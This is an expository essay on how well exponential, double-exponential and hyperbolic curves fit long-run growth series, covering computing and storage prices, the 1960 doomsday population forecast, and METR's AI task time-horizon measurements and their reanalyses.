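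The date of the slowdown depends on the measure and the method. Scores for completing a single task began to improve more slowly around 2005, when heat started to limit clock speeds. Scores for completing many tasks at once, which benefit from extra cores, kept improving at their earlier pace until about 2015. Coyle and Hampton allowed the growth rate to change only in 2005 and 2015, so they could not have dated a slowdown to 2010. The journal version of their study, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), dates the slowdown to 2010.

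Graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel, are now the main hardware for AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* cites an estimate that their speed doubled every 2.4 years between 2006 and 2017. AI Impacts found that computing power per dollar had recently grown more slowly than its earlier rate of tenfold every four years, but found no sign of a further slowdown between 2011 and 2017.

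### Testing Kurzweil's curve against later chips

*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a LessWrong post, disagrees with these estimates. It adds a $270 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart of computing power per $1,000 and claims that the double exponential has held for 123 years. The author fitted a new curve by eye and got a current doubling time of 0.93 years. The author argues that other studies find longer doubling times because they look at a single type of chip whose progress is levelling off, while the long-run trend depends on new types taking over.

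The post's own figures don't support this. One commenter asked how the curve would perform on data it had not been fitted to, and Kurzweil's 2005 formula allows that test. For 2023 it gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000. The $270 card reaches 8 × 10^13, and the best chip in the post's table reaches 1.3 × 10^14. Another commenter objected that the table ignores the matrix-multiplication circuits in some cards. Counting those at low precision, and assuming the chip can skip half of the numbers, raises the best figure to about 8 × 10^14.

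The table below compares these results with three forecasts. All of them start from the level that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2005.

| Forecast for 2023 | Calculations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 1 × 10^16 |
| Constant growth at the formula's rate for 2005 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Constant growth at Nordhaus's average rate for 1940–2001 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Actual chips, depending on how we count | 0.8 to 8 × 10^14 |

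The double exponential's prediction is too high by a factor of 13 to 130. Even constant growth at the 2005 rate gives too high a value, so growth seems to have slowed after 2005. Growth at Nordhaus's average rate, which is roughly the rate a piecewise exponential with a break around the war would have predicted, gives a value within the range of actual chips.

This test is rough because it assumes that real computers were on Kurzweil's curve in 2005 and treats several different kinds of calculation as equal. But some of the errors favour the double exponential. The post's prices cover only graphics cards, not the rest of the computer, and low-precision calculations are easier than those older machines performed. Correcting for either would make the shortfall larger.

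A slow period does not prove that acceleration is over. Growth was below 30 per cent in the two decades before 1980, but the next two decades were the fastest on record. The post's author could say that the 2010s were another such pause. Computing power per dollar in 2030 will provide a better test because the forecasts are so far apart. It should be about ten times the 2023 level if growth is exponential and, by the post's estimate, about a thousand times that level if the old curve resumes.

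Other commenters doubted that it could resume, because transistors can't be smaller than atoms and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The author replied that the curve measures calculations per dollar, so cheaper manufacturing could sustain it even if chips stopped improving. However, Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate by Steve Jurvetson that the cost of building a chip factory was doubling every three years.

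### Storage since 2011

Storage per dollar departed from its trend more abruptly. Rieber reports that the price of hard-disk storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat, which matches the stall from 2011 to 2015 mentioned in the introduction.

Four flat years leave storage per dollar at about one seventh of the level implied by the earlier average growth rate of 0.50 per year. The hyperbola and the double exponential would have missed by more, since they predict faster growth than before. But a flood is weak evidence about the shape of long-run growth. If growth had then returned to its old pace, the floods would be a single large shock in a random walk, and the growth rate would be unchanged.

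The slowdown in computer memory is harder to explain as an accident. For twenty years, manufacturers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years, which is a doubling time of 1.5 years. The doubling time rose to two years from 1998 and to four years between 2006 and 2010. Rieber also found that the price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after that.

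The memory chip figures show that doubling times can lengthen for years in a technology closely related to storage, which can't happen under either a hyperbola or a double exponential. They don't test the fitted curves directly, because Koh and Magee's storage series doesn't include memory chips. The follow-up studies cover computing and storage, so the two transmission series remain untested. One of these, kilobits per second, is the only series in which the hyperbola beat the piecewise exponential.

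## Can data reveal a finite-time singularity?

The estimated singularity dates for the six information-technology series were too uncertain to use. Longer series would help, but part of the difficulty is that a hyperbola and a double exponential can have the same level, growth rate and acceleration at one date and stay close for decades, although only the hyperbola goes to infinity in finite time.

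### Matching three curves at one date

Suppose we count time from a date when a hyperbola has T years left, so that its singularity falls at t = T. If we set performance to 1 at that date and write x for t/T, the hyperbola is

log y = −q·log(1 − x)

At t = 0 its growth rate is q/T, and the growth rate is rising by q/T² per year. The double exponential with the same three values is q(e^x − 1), and the matching quadratic exponent is q(x + x²/2). We can compare them by writing each as a power series:

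- Hyperbola: q(x + x²/2 + x³/3 + x⁴/4 + …)
- Double exponential: q(x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + …)
- Quadratic exponent: q(x + x²/2)

The hyperbola and the double exponential agree in their first two terms because we matched their growth rate and acceleration. They differ only from the third term on, by about qx³/6, which is tiny while t is small compared with T.

For example, let q be 10 and T be 40 years, so that performance doubles every 2.8 years at the matching date. The table shows log y for each curve.

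| Years from the matching date | Hyperbola | Double exponential | Quadratic exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −6.93 | −6.32 | −5.00 |
| −20 | −4.05 | −3.93 | −3.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.84 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 6.93 | 6.49 | 6.25 |
| 30 | 13.9 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| 39 | 36.9 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

Between 20 years before the matching date and 10 years after it, the hyperbola and the double exponential differ by at most 0.12, which is less than the typical residual of 0.2 in the earlier examples. The gap is 0.61 at year −40 and 0.44 at year 20, or about three and two typical residuals. One year before the singularity, the gap is 20.4, which makes the hyperbola about 700 million times as high as the double exponential.

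### How refitting narrows the gap

In practice, an analyst fits each curve to the whole series, which brings the curves closer together. Suppose the true curve is the hyperbola, with one observation a year from year −40 to year 20. The least-squares double exponential then differs from the hyperbola by at most 0.25, and typically by about 0.08.

With independent errors of 0.2, those 61 observations would still favour the hyperbola by about 200 to 1. But if the errors are correlated over five years, they can hide a slowly changing gap, and the evidence ratio drops to about 4 to 1.

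If the observations stop at year 0 instead, there are 40 years of data and 40 years left. The refitted curves stay within about 4 per cent of each other throughout, and the evidence ratio is close to 1 even with independent errors.

We can turn this into a rough rule. If a series is L years long and ends s years before the singularity, the gap that remains after refitting is proportional to

q·(L/(L + 2s))³

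The cube is 0.04 when the time left equals the length of the series, 0.22 when it is a third of that length, and 0.58 when it is a tenth. For the same number of observations, the log-likelihood difference is more than 200 times as large in the last case as in the first, because it depends on the square of the gap. Most of the power to tell the curves apart therefore comes from data in the final years before the singularity.

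### Why early dates are easier to exclude than late ones

The growth rate of a hyperbola is q/s, where s is the time left, and it rises by q/s² per year. Dividing the first by the second gives

time left = growth rate / yearly increase in the growth rate

The growth rate is fairly easy to measure, but its yearly increase is not. Suppose we know that the growth rate is 0.25 and estimate that it is rising by 0.00625 per year, with a standard error of 0.003. The best estimate of the time left until the singularity is 40 years, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 21 to about 680 years. If the standard error were 0.0035, the interval for the yearly increase would include zero. We could then rule out a singularity within 19 years, but we could not set a latest date for one.

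We can also check for a singularity without knowing q, because a hyperbola s years from its singularity has twice the growth rate it had s years earlier. A singularity five years away would mean that the growth rate had doubled in the past five years, which would be easy to detect. If the singularity were 400 years away, the growth rate five years ago would have been only 1.2 per cent lower than today's, and we would need four centuries of data to see it double.

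The likelihood for the singularity date has a long tail to the right because the best-fitting hyperbola approaches an exponential as the date moves further away. The likelihood then levels off at the exponential's value instead of falling to zero. In the invented series used to illustrate the likelihood-ratio test, the exponential's log-likelihood was 3 points below the hyperbola's, so every very late date would have about 5 per cent of the likelihood of the best one.

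If the tail never reaches zero, a Bayesian analyst can't treat all future dates as equally probable before seeing the data, because the total weight on late dates would be infinite. Treating all values of 1/s as equally probable, from zero up to some maximum, gives a usable answer, but this assumption favours early dates. The data can't determine which of the two assumptions is right.

The lower bound excludes an early singularity only if growth follows a hyperbola. Otherwise, a technology that has grown at a steady pace until now could still speed up suddenly next year.

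### Physical limits

Nagy and colleagues concluded that if their hyperbolas were correct, a change of regime was inevitable, because infinite performance is impossible. They suggested the limit on how fast a quantum system can change as a possible cause, citing work by Levitin and Toffoli.

But physical limits are a poor reason to prefer another unbounded curve, such as Kurzweil's double exponential, because it would eventually pass them too. The next table gives the dates for the example above. The exponential in the table keeps the growth rate of 0.25 from the matching date.

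| Limit, relative to performance at the matching date | Hyperbola reaches it | Double exponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | year 20 | year 21 | year 28 |
| 10 million times | year 32 | year 38 | year 64 |
| 10^40 times | 1.5 days before year 40 | year 93 | year 368 |

Whether later data can ever distinguish the hyperbola from the double exponential depends on how much the technology can still improve. If the limit is only 1,000 times the current level, the two curves reach it within about a year of each other. Actual growth would probably slow before then, so the technology would never reach the range where the curves differ most. If the limit is 10 million times the current level, the hyperbola is far above the double exponential when it reaches the limit, and an analyst could tell which curve the technology had followed.

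The meaning of the singularity date also depends on how distant the limit is. A technology on the hyperbola would reach a very distant limit at practically the singularity date, but if the limit is nearby, growth has to change many years earlier.

### The 1960 population forecast

The singularity date in the introduction's population example has now passed, so we can compare the forecast with the outcome. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out those that seemed to be copied from one another. They fitted a hyperbola by least squares and got

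N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent had a margin of 0.009, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by 7 per cent.

This was nearly an ideal case in one respect, because the series was almost 2,000 years long and the singularity was only 69 years away. The data therefore reached back far enough to show growth doubling several times. Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that, with the formula and the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

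The early data were weaker than the 7 per cent suggests. The formula gives about 95 million people in year 0, but Johansen and Sornette put the population of 2,000 years ago at about 300 million. They also note that the world population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression. Regression smooths the figures, so a smooth curve will naturally fit them.

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The dates at which population reached 3, 4, 5 and 6 billion are from Johansen and Sornette, and the figure for 2024 is from the UN (2024). Growth rates are yearly averages since the previous row.

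| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth rate | Formula's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2024 | 8.2 | 76 | 1.2% | 9.7% |

Growth fell below the formula's rate between 1974 and 1987, but population stayed above the curve until the early 1990s because it had started ahead. This explains an apparent disagreement about when the forecast failed. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that population began to fall behind around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* describes it as ahead of schedule in 1994. The formula gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, and interpolating population between the dates above gives the same number.

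Judged only by total population, the forecast looked successful for more than thirty years. The growth rate showed signs of failure earlier, but they were hard to interpret at first. According to FRED's *Population Growth for World*, growth was 2.12 per cent in 1963 and stayed between 2.04 and 2.09 per cent for the next seven years, so in 1970 the rate could have either peaked or only paused in its rise.

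World population growth peaked and has since fallen to about 0.9 per cent a year, by Our World in Data's estimates. The average number of children per woman dropped from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a mechanism to hold population constant, which they thought would require roughly halving the birth rate. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and it fell without any worldwide system of control.

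Limits on human reproduction would have kept population from following the hyperbola before lack of space did. Under the 1960 formula, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the singularity, so by May 2025 the population would have had to double in nine months. Every woman and girl on Earth would have needed to give birth to twins in that time, with nobody dying. The formula reaches one person per square metre of land only about 11 hours before the singularity.

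### How the date moved

In *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, Hüsler and Sornette (2011) later fitted the same kind of curve to two separate periods and got singularity dates almost two thousand years apart.

| Fit | Data | Exponent q | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hüsler and Sornette, earlier window | 1850–1965 | 0.5 | 1988 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 0–1958 | 0.99 | 2026 |
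| Johansen and Sornette | 0–1998 | 1.9 | 2078 |
| Hüsler and Sornette, later window | 1970–2008 | 0.29 | 3939 |

The year 3939 comes from a curve that is almost a straight line. Hüsler and Sornette added a constant to both the hyperbola and the exponential, which can change how growth looks, as we saw earlier. In both fits to the later window, the number of people added each year rises by less than 0.1 per cent a year. When yearly additions are nearly constant, the percentage growth rate falls. Hüsler and Sornette nevertheless preferred the exponential for this period. They thought growth had stabilised at about 1 per cent, which would bring the population to more than 13 billion by 2079. The UN now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

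Johansen and Sornette called a simple hyperbolic fit "highly degenerate" because many different solutions had almost the same error. When they fixed the singularity at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves captured the acceleration. The curves with later singularities fitted recent data better and early data worse.

To narrow the range, they added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. This reduced the typical error to about a quarter, but it required three more parameters, and the series had few points. The best solution put the singularity in 2056 and the second-best in 2079.

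The published range of 2052 ± 10 comes from refitting the curve after adding or removing a few observations. Seven of the eight data sets gave similar dates. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a different date, which was left out of the range. These data sets consist mostly of the same observations, so their agreement is weak evidence about the error in the date. The second-best solution also lies well outside the range.

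The simple hyperbola with a singularity in 2078 has done better than the 1960 formula, but not well. It gives about 11.5 billion people for 2024, or 40 per cent too many, and a growth rate of 3.6 per cent.

### A warning or an accident of the window

Hüsler and Sornette argue that critics of the 1960 paper took the singularity too literally. In physics, formulas for melting or magnetisation often contain a singularity at the point where a material changes state. The singularity correctly marks where the formula stops applying, although nothing actually becomes infinite. They likewise read a good hyperbolic fit to population as a sign that growth is approaching a new regime.

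Johansen and Sornette add that friction and finite size smooth out any real singularity, so the change should begin before the fitted date. They compare this to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. They date the peak in population growth to 1970, about 80 years before their fitted singularity. Because this gap is only 4 per cent of the period they studied, they count the slowdown as evidence for their view.

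Population growth did change within a few years of the 1960 paper, after centuries of acceleration, which counts in favour of the warning. But the figure of 4 per cent makes the match look closer than it is. Under the 1960 formula, population doubled fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958. It would have doubled another five times by late 2024, and without limit in the two years after that. Most of the growth comes shortly before the singularity, so stopping 80 years early means missing nearly all of it.

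The fitted date will also be close whenever growth is fast. The time left is q divided by the growth rate, so with q near 1 and growth of 1.5 per cent a year, a hyperbola always puts the singularity about 67 years ahead. The fit would give the same date even if growth were about to slow for unrelated reasons.

Data up to 1958 gave a singularity date of 2026, while data from 1850 to 1965 gave 1988. Both windows end before the change, so their estimates should have agreed if the date were informative. The exact dates therefore look like artifacts of the data window. Such rapid acceleration can't last, but this weaker claim follows from the limits on growth and doesn't require fitting a singularity.

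Atmospheric carbon dioxide is a second example from the same paper. Hüsler and Sornette got a singularity in 2304 from data for 1850–1954 and in 2132 from data for 1959–2009, but an exponential fitted practically as well in both windows. For the whole period, they called the hyperbola the clear winner, with a singularity in 2129. Its squared error was 12 per cent lower than the exponential's, which isn't much for a curve with an extra parameter, especially since the series joins ice-core and air measurements and its errors are probably correlated.

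A better test of the warning would use many unrelated series that have already changed regime. An analyst could fit a hyperbola to the data before each change and check whether the changes came closer to the fitted singularity dates than chance would predict. Population is a single case, and analysts chose it because its acceleration was striking.

### Whether theory can choose the curve

If several curves fit the data equally well, a theory of growth might still favour one of them. Von Foerster and colleagues had such a theory. Most species compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. But people can communicate and form coalitions, and a larger coalition might be better at overcoming natural hazards. The population's growth rate would then increase with its size.

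This theory explains why growth might accelerate, but not by how much. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the growth rate was a power of population and estimated the exponent from the data. The theory also has a limited range. Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and von Foerster and colleagues accepted that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back.

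Hüsler and Sornette offer a more detailed model, adapted from Kremer's, in which technology A and population L affect each other. With one simple choice of parameters, it becomes

dA/dt = L·A

dL/dt = L·A^(3/4)

apart from constant factors. If population stays fixed, technology grows exponentially. If technology stays fixed, population grows exponentially. When both are free to change, each speeds up the other, and near the singularity L grows like 1/(T − t) and A like 1/(T − t)^(4/3). An analyst who studied either part alone would find nothing faster than an exponential.

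The singularity depends on both links. If technology stopped affecting the growth rate of population, technology would grow double exponentially, as in Kurzweil's first model, without reaching a singularity. In reality, people had fewer children as countries became richer and healthier, so the link from technology to population growth did more than level off. An analyst in 1960 could not have predicted this change from the model.

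We can see the general problem by writing the growth rate as a function g of log performance, ℓ. The time needed to reach infinite performance is

∫ dℓ/g(ℓ)

from the current level to infinity. There is a singularity if this integral is finite. In the example at the start of this section, g rises exponentially with ℓ and the integral is 40 years. The first thousandfold improvement takes 20 of them, and all later improvement takes the other 20. If the growth rate stopped rising after the first thousandfold improvement, nobody could tell from data up to that point, but growth would be exponential from then on and the integral would be infinite.

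Whether a curve diverges in finite time depends on how growth behaves at levels of performance that nobody has reached. A theory can justify predictions about those levels only if there are independent reasons to think the feedback it describes will continue there. For computing, researchers could measure each step of the feedback separately, for instance by testing how much faster engineers design a chip when they have ten times the computing power. If the gain shrank as computers improved, that would be evidence against a hyperbola, even if the performance data still fitted one.

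## A current case: the task lengths AI systems can complete

METR's published measurements of AI time horizons cover only seven years, but the longest horizon doubled about 14 times in that period. World population doubled fewer than five times in the two thousand years before the 1960 forecast. Even with so many doublings, the rival curves are hard to tell apart, because the latest measurements, which matter most for this purpose, are also the least certain.

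### The series up to May 2026

The table lists some of the main points. OpenAI developed the GPT and o systems, and Anthropic developed the Claude systems.

| AI system | Release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
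| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The values up to o3 come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in early 2026, so the figure for Opus 4.6 isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

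According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR made its last addition on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a system's 50 per cent horizon, METR needs tasks shorter than that horizon and longer ones that the system usually fails, but none of its roughly 230 tasks takes more than 30 hours. A statistician who works with METR has also said that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR had to estimate the length of the rest.

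*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates METR's trend, follows METR's rule of leaving out any system with a horizon above 16 hours. This avoids bad measurements but also removes the highest points at the end of the series, where acceleration would be easiest to see. An analyst could keep some of the information by recording these systems as "at least 16 hours" and using a likelihood that allows for such entries.

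### A faster trend since 2024

Between GPT-2 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the horizon doubled eight times, or once every 7.1 months. It then barely moved for six months. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 it doubled about 6.3 times in 21 months, or once every 3.3 months. A piecewise exponential with a break in the first half of 2024 would describe this well, apart from the pause.

METR's own estimates use all the frontier systems rather than a few endpoints. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, on the larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019–2025 (95 per cent interval 162 to 223 days) and 131 days for systems released since 2023 (107 to 161 days). The first estimate includes the systems in the second, so the early and late rates must differ by more than these two estimates do.

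METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 207 days for the full series and 143 days for systems from 2024 alone. Later data fit the faster rate better. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the two rates predict horizons of 4.9 and 7.7 hours for February 2026, while the measured horizon of Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons can grow in that range with little real progress. This could explain part of the speed-up, which began when the horizon was 9 minutes. It can't explain most of it, because growth continued at about the same pace after October 2024, when the horizon reached 29 minutes.

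The strength of the evidence for a break is harder to judge. METR had only seven frontier systems from 2024 and early 2025 when its paper came out. It said the faster trend might be noise and recommended a formal test for a change in slope. Such a test should use the stricter thresholds for an unknown break date, because people noticed the break by looking at the chart.

All the systems attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every horizon. METR is therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one system's horizon.

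*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggests that growth sped up because developers began using reinforcement learning around 2024 to train systems to carry out long sequences of actions. This training could keep growth fast for years, or it could provide a one-time gain that runs out. A piecewise exponential fits the data so far equally well in either case, but its forecast will be right only if growth stays fast.

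### How far the latest points could move

In March 2026 METR examined how much its estimates depend on its methods. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had inflated the horizons of recent systems by up to about 20 per cent. It focused on Opus 4.6, then the leading system and the one closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other systems' horizons change by only 5 to 10 per cent. The drop comes almost entirely from a few public problems in machine-learning research, each of which METR counts as an eight-hour task. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The horizon on private tasks alone is close to the 7.7 hours predicted from the 143-day doubling time.

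The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the success curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the system's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A steep logistic curve implies near-perfect results on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve less steep, and a less steep curve can fall to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

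The task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of 4. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks recorded as longest. A rough correction for this lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, depending on the method, and hardly affects systems before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

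There is also a bias in the other direction. METR measures task length using only the times of people who succeeded, and on many long tasks more than half of those who tried failed. If slower people were more likely to give up, the recorded lengths are too short. METR warned in its 2025 paper that it might be underestimating progress for this reason.

Most of the corrections that METR tried reduce the apparent acceleration, because they lower the latest points more than the earlier ones. With private tasks only and a correction for noise, METR's standard method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The average doubling time since GPT-4o is then 4.1 months instead of 3.3, which is still much shorter than before 2024.

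Errors in the estimated times for short tasks can also distort the trend. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated times. For systems from 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks, probably because the estimated times for easy problems were too low. METR had assigned 3.9 minutes to problems labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, but people who attempted four of them took 33 minutes on average. The low estimates made the horizons of weaker systems too short and the later growth too steep.

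### METR's case for an exponential

METR still fits an exponential. It says on its website that an exponential fits much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend, but this refers to the comparison in its 2025 paper. That comparison used systems released up to March 2025, so it leaves out most of the period of faster growth.

The paper charts the linear and hyperbolic fits but gives a score only for the exponential. The linear trend is easy to reject, since a horizon that grew by the same number of minutes each year could not have followed the observed path from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. The hyperbola's poor fit is more puzzling. A hyperbola with a large exponent q is almost an exponential, so if q is free, the hyperbola can't fit much worse than the exponential on the same error scale. METR's hyperbola probably had a fixed exponent, in which case the comparison rules out only one strongly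 curved hyperbola.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also considered a double exponential and a logistic curve. METR had data on only 12 frontier systems, so it thought extra parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve forecasts. It rejected the logistic because the data showed no sign of a slowdown, and without one the curve's ceiling is almost impossible to estimate.

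These are good reasons to use an exponential for a short forecast, but they aren't evidence that the growth rate is constant. METR doesn't expect the rate to stay constant, and lists limits on computing power as a reason for slower growth, and better training and the automation of AI research as reasons for faster growth.

### A sigmoid with a low ceiling

Ge and colleagues argue that the data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted the logistic curve

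h = γ/(1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Their data covered 15 frontier systems, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The fitted inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, was 6 June 2025.

They also fitted their model that multiplies base capability by reasoning, trying three kinds of curve for the two components, and scored everything on raw horizons:

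| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 511.80 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 |

The single logistic has by far the lowest error in the table, but it was the only model fitted to minimise that error. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in logarithms, and the three other models were fitted to maximise the likelihood of the results on individual tasks. The same kind of mismatch undid the August 2025 claim of a hyperbola. The spline's poor score is a sign of the problem, because a spline can approximate most smooth curves, yet this one had a larger error than METR's exponential.

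Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

The text doesn't give the logistic curve's ceiling γ, but we can put a limit on it. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 137 minutes. The mean squared errors must be in squared minutes, since in squared hours even the smallest would imply a typical miss of more than five hours, longer than any horizon in the data. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 systems allows a miss of at most 20 minutes for any one system. The curve was therefore below 157 minutes in August 2025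 and lower still in June, so the ceiling is below 5 hours 15 minutes.

The paper is dated 4 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 12 hours is more than twice this limit. The estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks is also above the limit, and falls to about the limit only after a further correction for noise. Even allowing for the wide confidence intervals, the limit looks much too low, as early logistic estimates often are.

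Their two-part model is harder to reject. It puts the inflection for base capability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's series ended in May, too early to distinguish the two curves. Opus 4.6 was probably well above both. Even starting from o3, which was already above the trend, METR's full-series trend gives only about 5 hours for Opus 4.6's release date.

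Even if the model is right about reasoning, another breakthrough could start a new wave of growth. Ge and colleagues accept this and say that predicting one requires knowledge of the field. So their disagreement with METR is partly about whether breakthroughs will keep arriving, which can't be determined by fitting a curve to past horizons.

### Four shapes in one model

METR first estimates each system's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, does both at once. It gives every AI system an ability and every task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

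Ability then follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a saturating curve. Because difficulty is linear in the logarithm of task length, the horizon grows exponentially if ability follows a straight line, and its exponent is quadratic in time if ability follows a quadratic. The power law can curve upward or downward, and the saturating curve approaches a ceiling. The table gives the average forecast for when the 50 per cent horizon will reach one month and 125 years, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

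| Curve for ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

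The average forecasts of the three rising curves differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by two and a half years for 125-year tasks. The intervals are probably too narrow because the model treats the times humans take to complete the tasks as exact.

The reanalysis compares the curves by leave-one-out cross-validation, and their scores, which are log-likelihoods, differ by at most about 6 points. Taken at face value, a 6-point difference is an evidence ratio of about 400 to 1, but the real evidence is weaker because the scores have standard errors and results on related tasks aren't independent. Leave-one-out cross-validation is also a poor test of the trend, because a system's results on all the other tasks already show roughly how able it is, whatever curve ability follows over time.

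The reanalysis also included a curve with a finite-time singularity. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, here a range of singularity dates considered plausible before seeing the data, and informative data narrow or shift that range. In this case the range hardly changed, so any singularity date from the model would just reflect the prior.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole series well. The author refitted the four curves to all the available data, and their scores differed by at most about 3 points. The longer series showed a visible bend around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which no single smooth curve matched well. A piecewise exponential (a line with a break) seems the most natural description of the bend. The author thought it would look better but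 didn't fit one because the computations took too long.

The required success rate also affects the dates. If the system has to succeed 80 per cent of the time on a randomly chosen task, rather than on one of average difficulty for its length, the linear forecast for one-month tasks moves from February 2029 to October 2030. The reanalysis concluded that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long. The statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks with estimated lengths. The disagreement is large, but it mostly shifts the whole series up or down without changing its curvature.

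### Horizons relative to people

People also fail more often on longer tasks. By METR's method, the people who attempted its tasks had a 50 per cent horizon of only about 1.5 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes to compare AI systems with people instead of with a fixed success rate. Suppose that the log-odds of success on a task of d minutes are α + β·log₂ d for an AI system and αₕ + βₕ·log₂ d for people. The two curves cross at

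H = 2^((αₕ − α)/(β − βₕ))

which is the human-relative horizon. The human values are αₕ = 2.55 and βₕ = −0.39, and GPT-5 has α = 4.1 and β = −0.58. With unrounded values, the crossing is at 269 minutes. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's participants on tasks shorter than this, and less reliable on longer ones.

An exponential fitted to this measure doubles every 1.9 months. The post also fitted a hyperbola and compared the two using the AIC corrected for small samples. The hyperbola did better on the human-relative horizon, with a singularity in 2026, while the exponential did better on METR's own 50 per cent horizon. According to the post, the measurements for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too unreliable to include, and the result was sensitive to the choice of systems.

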